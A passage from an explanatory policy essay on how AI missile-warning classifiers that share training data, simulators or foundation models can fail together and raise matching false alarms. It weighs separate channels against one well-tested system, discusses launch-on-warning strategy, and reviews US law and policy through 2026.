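This is a mathematical advance, but an impractical way to build two warning classifiers. The data needed grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 100 million in this example. When there are only a few models, Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to collect more data and give each model a separate share.

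The theorem also does not cover the unfamiliar rockets, because it requires q to be below one half and each classifier gets those rockets wrong 60 per cent of the time. Another of the paper's results shows why no training procedure can be relied on here. In the worst case, the dataset must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the chance of a joint failure on a rare input down to γ. A chance of 1 in 10,000 takes about twice as much data as 1 in 100, and 1 in a million takes three times as much. That is a modest increase if the new data are real observations.

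When no more data are available, splitting an archive in two and training a model on each half can still help. Each model is less accurate than one trained on the whole archive, but the two may fail together less often than that single model fails. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the type of model used can represent the right answer. If it can't, two classifiers that each err on 159 of 10,000 launches could share anywhere from 2.5 to 159 errors, even when trained on separate halves.

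A shared foundation model adds another source of joint errors. Suppose one in ten such models has a flaw that makes any classifier adapted from it misjudge x half the time, while classifiers adapted from the others misjudge x 1 per cent of the time. If two contractors chose their foundation models separately at random, the probability that both classifiers would misjudge x would be 0.35 per cent. If they adapted the same model, it would be 2.5 per cent. Adapting the same model again would not generally repair the flaw.

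### The price of separation and the case for one system

Separating the channels turns joint errors into disagreements. Two simulators with no common gaps would prevent 35 of the 37 joint false alarms, but each classifier would still make 159 errors. The number of launches on which they disagreed would rise from 244 to 314, and officers would have to resolve every disagreement. NORAD had the same problem in the 1980s, when its command posts used different software. During a submarine attack, a two-minute argument about which classifier was right could use up most of the time left for a decision.

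Few contractors have both the security clearances and the experience to build a missile-warning classifier, and splitting the work among them could leave each team with less data and less money for testing. Each added channel also needs links to the others, so comparing results directly takes one link for two channels and six for four. These links can introduce faults of their own, as the voting devices in the reactor design did.

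A single well-tested system can be safer than several weak ones. Suppose a budget covers either one classifier that errs on 5 events in 10,000 or two that each err on 30. The pair will err together less often than the single classifier errs only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.16. At 0.39, the average in one of the language-model studies, the pair would err together on about 12 events in 10,000, more than twice the single classifier's rate. If both had to recognise an attack before anyone acted, the pair would also miss more real attacks.

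This argument is persuasive for two classifiers that use data from the same satellite. It is weaker when one uses satellite data and the other radar, because the different physics should keep the correlation lower. Two systems can also sometimes reveal an error by disagreeing, which a single system cannot do. And if the single system's excellent test score came from the simulator it trained on, its true error rate could be much worse than 5 in 10,000. A limited budget would probably be better spent on one good classifier for each sensor, with separate evidence about foreign missiles, than on several classifiers for each.

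### Relying less on warning

A government can also reduce the harm from joint errors by waiting longer before it launches. If leaders wait for nuclear detonations, they will learn that an alarm was false when nothing lands, even if every channel made the same mistake. Waiting that long requires weapons, communications and leaders that can survive a first strike.

Some strategists think such a delay weakens deterrence. Missiles in fixed silos might be destroyed before anyone could launch them, and an enemy who expected the delay might hope to destroy the leadership and its communications before an order went out. The option to launch early is supposed to remove that hope. Supporters of waiting can reply that submarines at sea could still retaliate, so an attacker could not count on escaping punishment.

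Shanahan (2025), a US lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI systems able to find submarines or mobile launchers could make a country doubt its ability to retaliate, and so increase the incentive to strike first. Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

American law also keeps a large silo-based force in place. Every annual defence act since fiscal year 2017 had required the Air Force to deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles. According to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the act for 2026 made the requirement permanent. The provision doesn't require a president to launch on warning, but it preserves the missiles for which waiting is riskiest.

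### What law and diplomacy require

The main American policies and the 2024 statement with China protect human control over nuclear weapons, but none requires the evidence behind a launch decision to come from independent channels.

The United States promised to keep a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The promise covers actions that inform a president's decision as well as those that carry it out, so it extends to missile warning. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, describes the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as much simpler and less expansive. Vaddi considered it a success that both governments included a matching sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

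Shanahan finds that consensus encouraging, but argues that it draws attention away from the risk of AI giving leaders false confidence in their information. A president who saw two matching false alarms and personally ordered a launch would have complied with the 2024 statement, and further pledges of human control would not address this risk. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Extending this disclosure to classifiers and simulators would help officers recognise when two reports share a source.

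The US defence act for 2025 does not include separate warning channels in its list of nuclear safeguards. The act's text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, presents AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

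The 2026 act comes closer to addressing the technical problem. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard assessment for AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, so a classifier used by a few warning crews might not qualify. The act also calls for security standards against data poisoning and tampering, which could protect a shared archive from sabotage but not from accidental gaps in its data.

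In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls for systems that people can control and for models from multiple vendors, though several vendors could still use the same simulator. The memorandum may be more useful for staggering updates. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that it bars vendors from modifying deployed systems without approval, so the government could decide when each channel changes.

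A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also create a repository of AI failures and near misses. If the repository covered warning software, and each entry recorded what the other channel reported at the time, it could provide some of the missing data on joint errors. The draft assigns operational testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.
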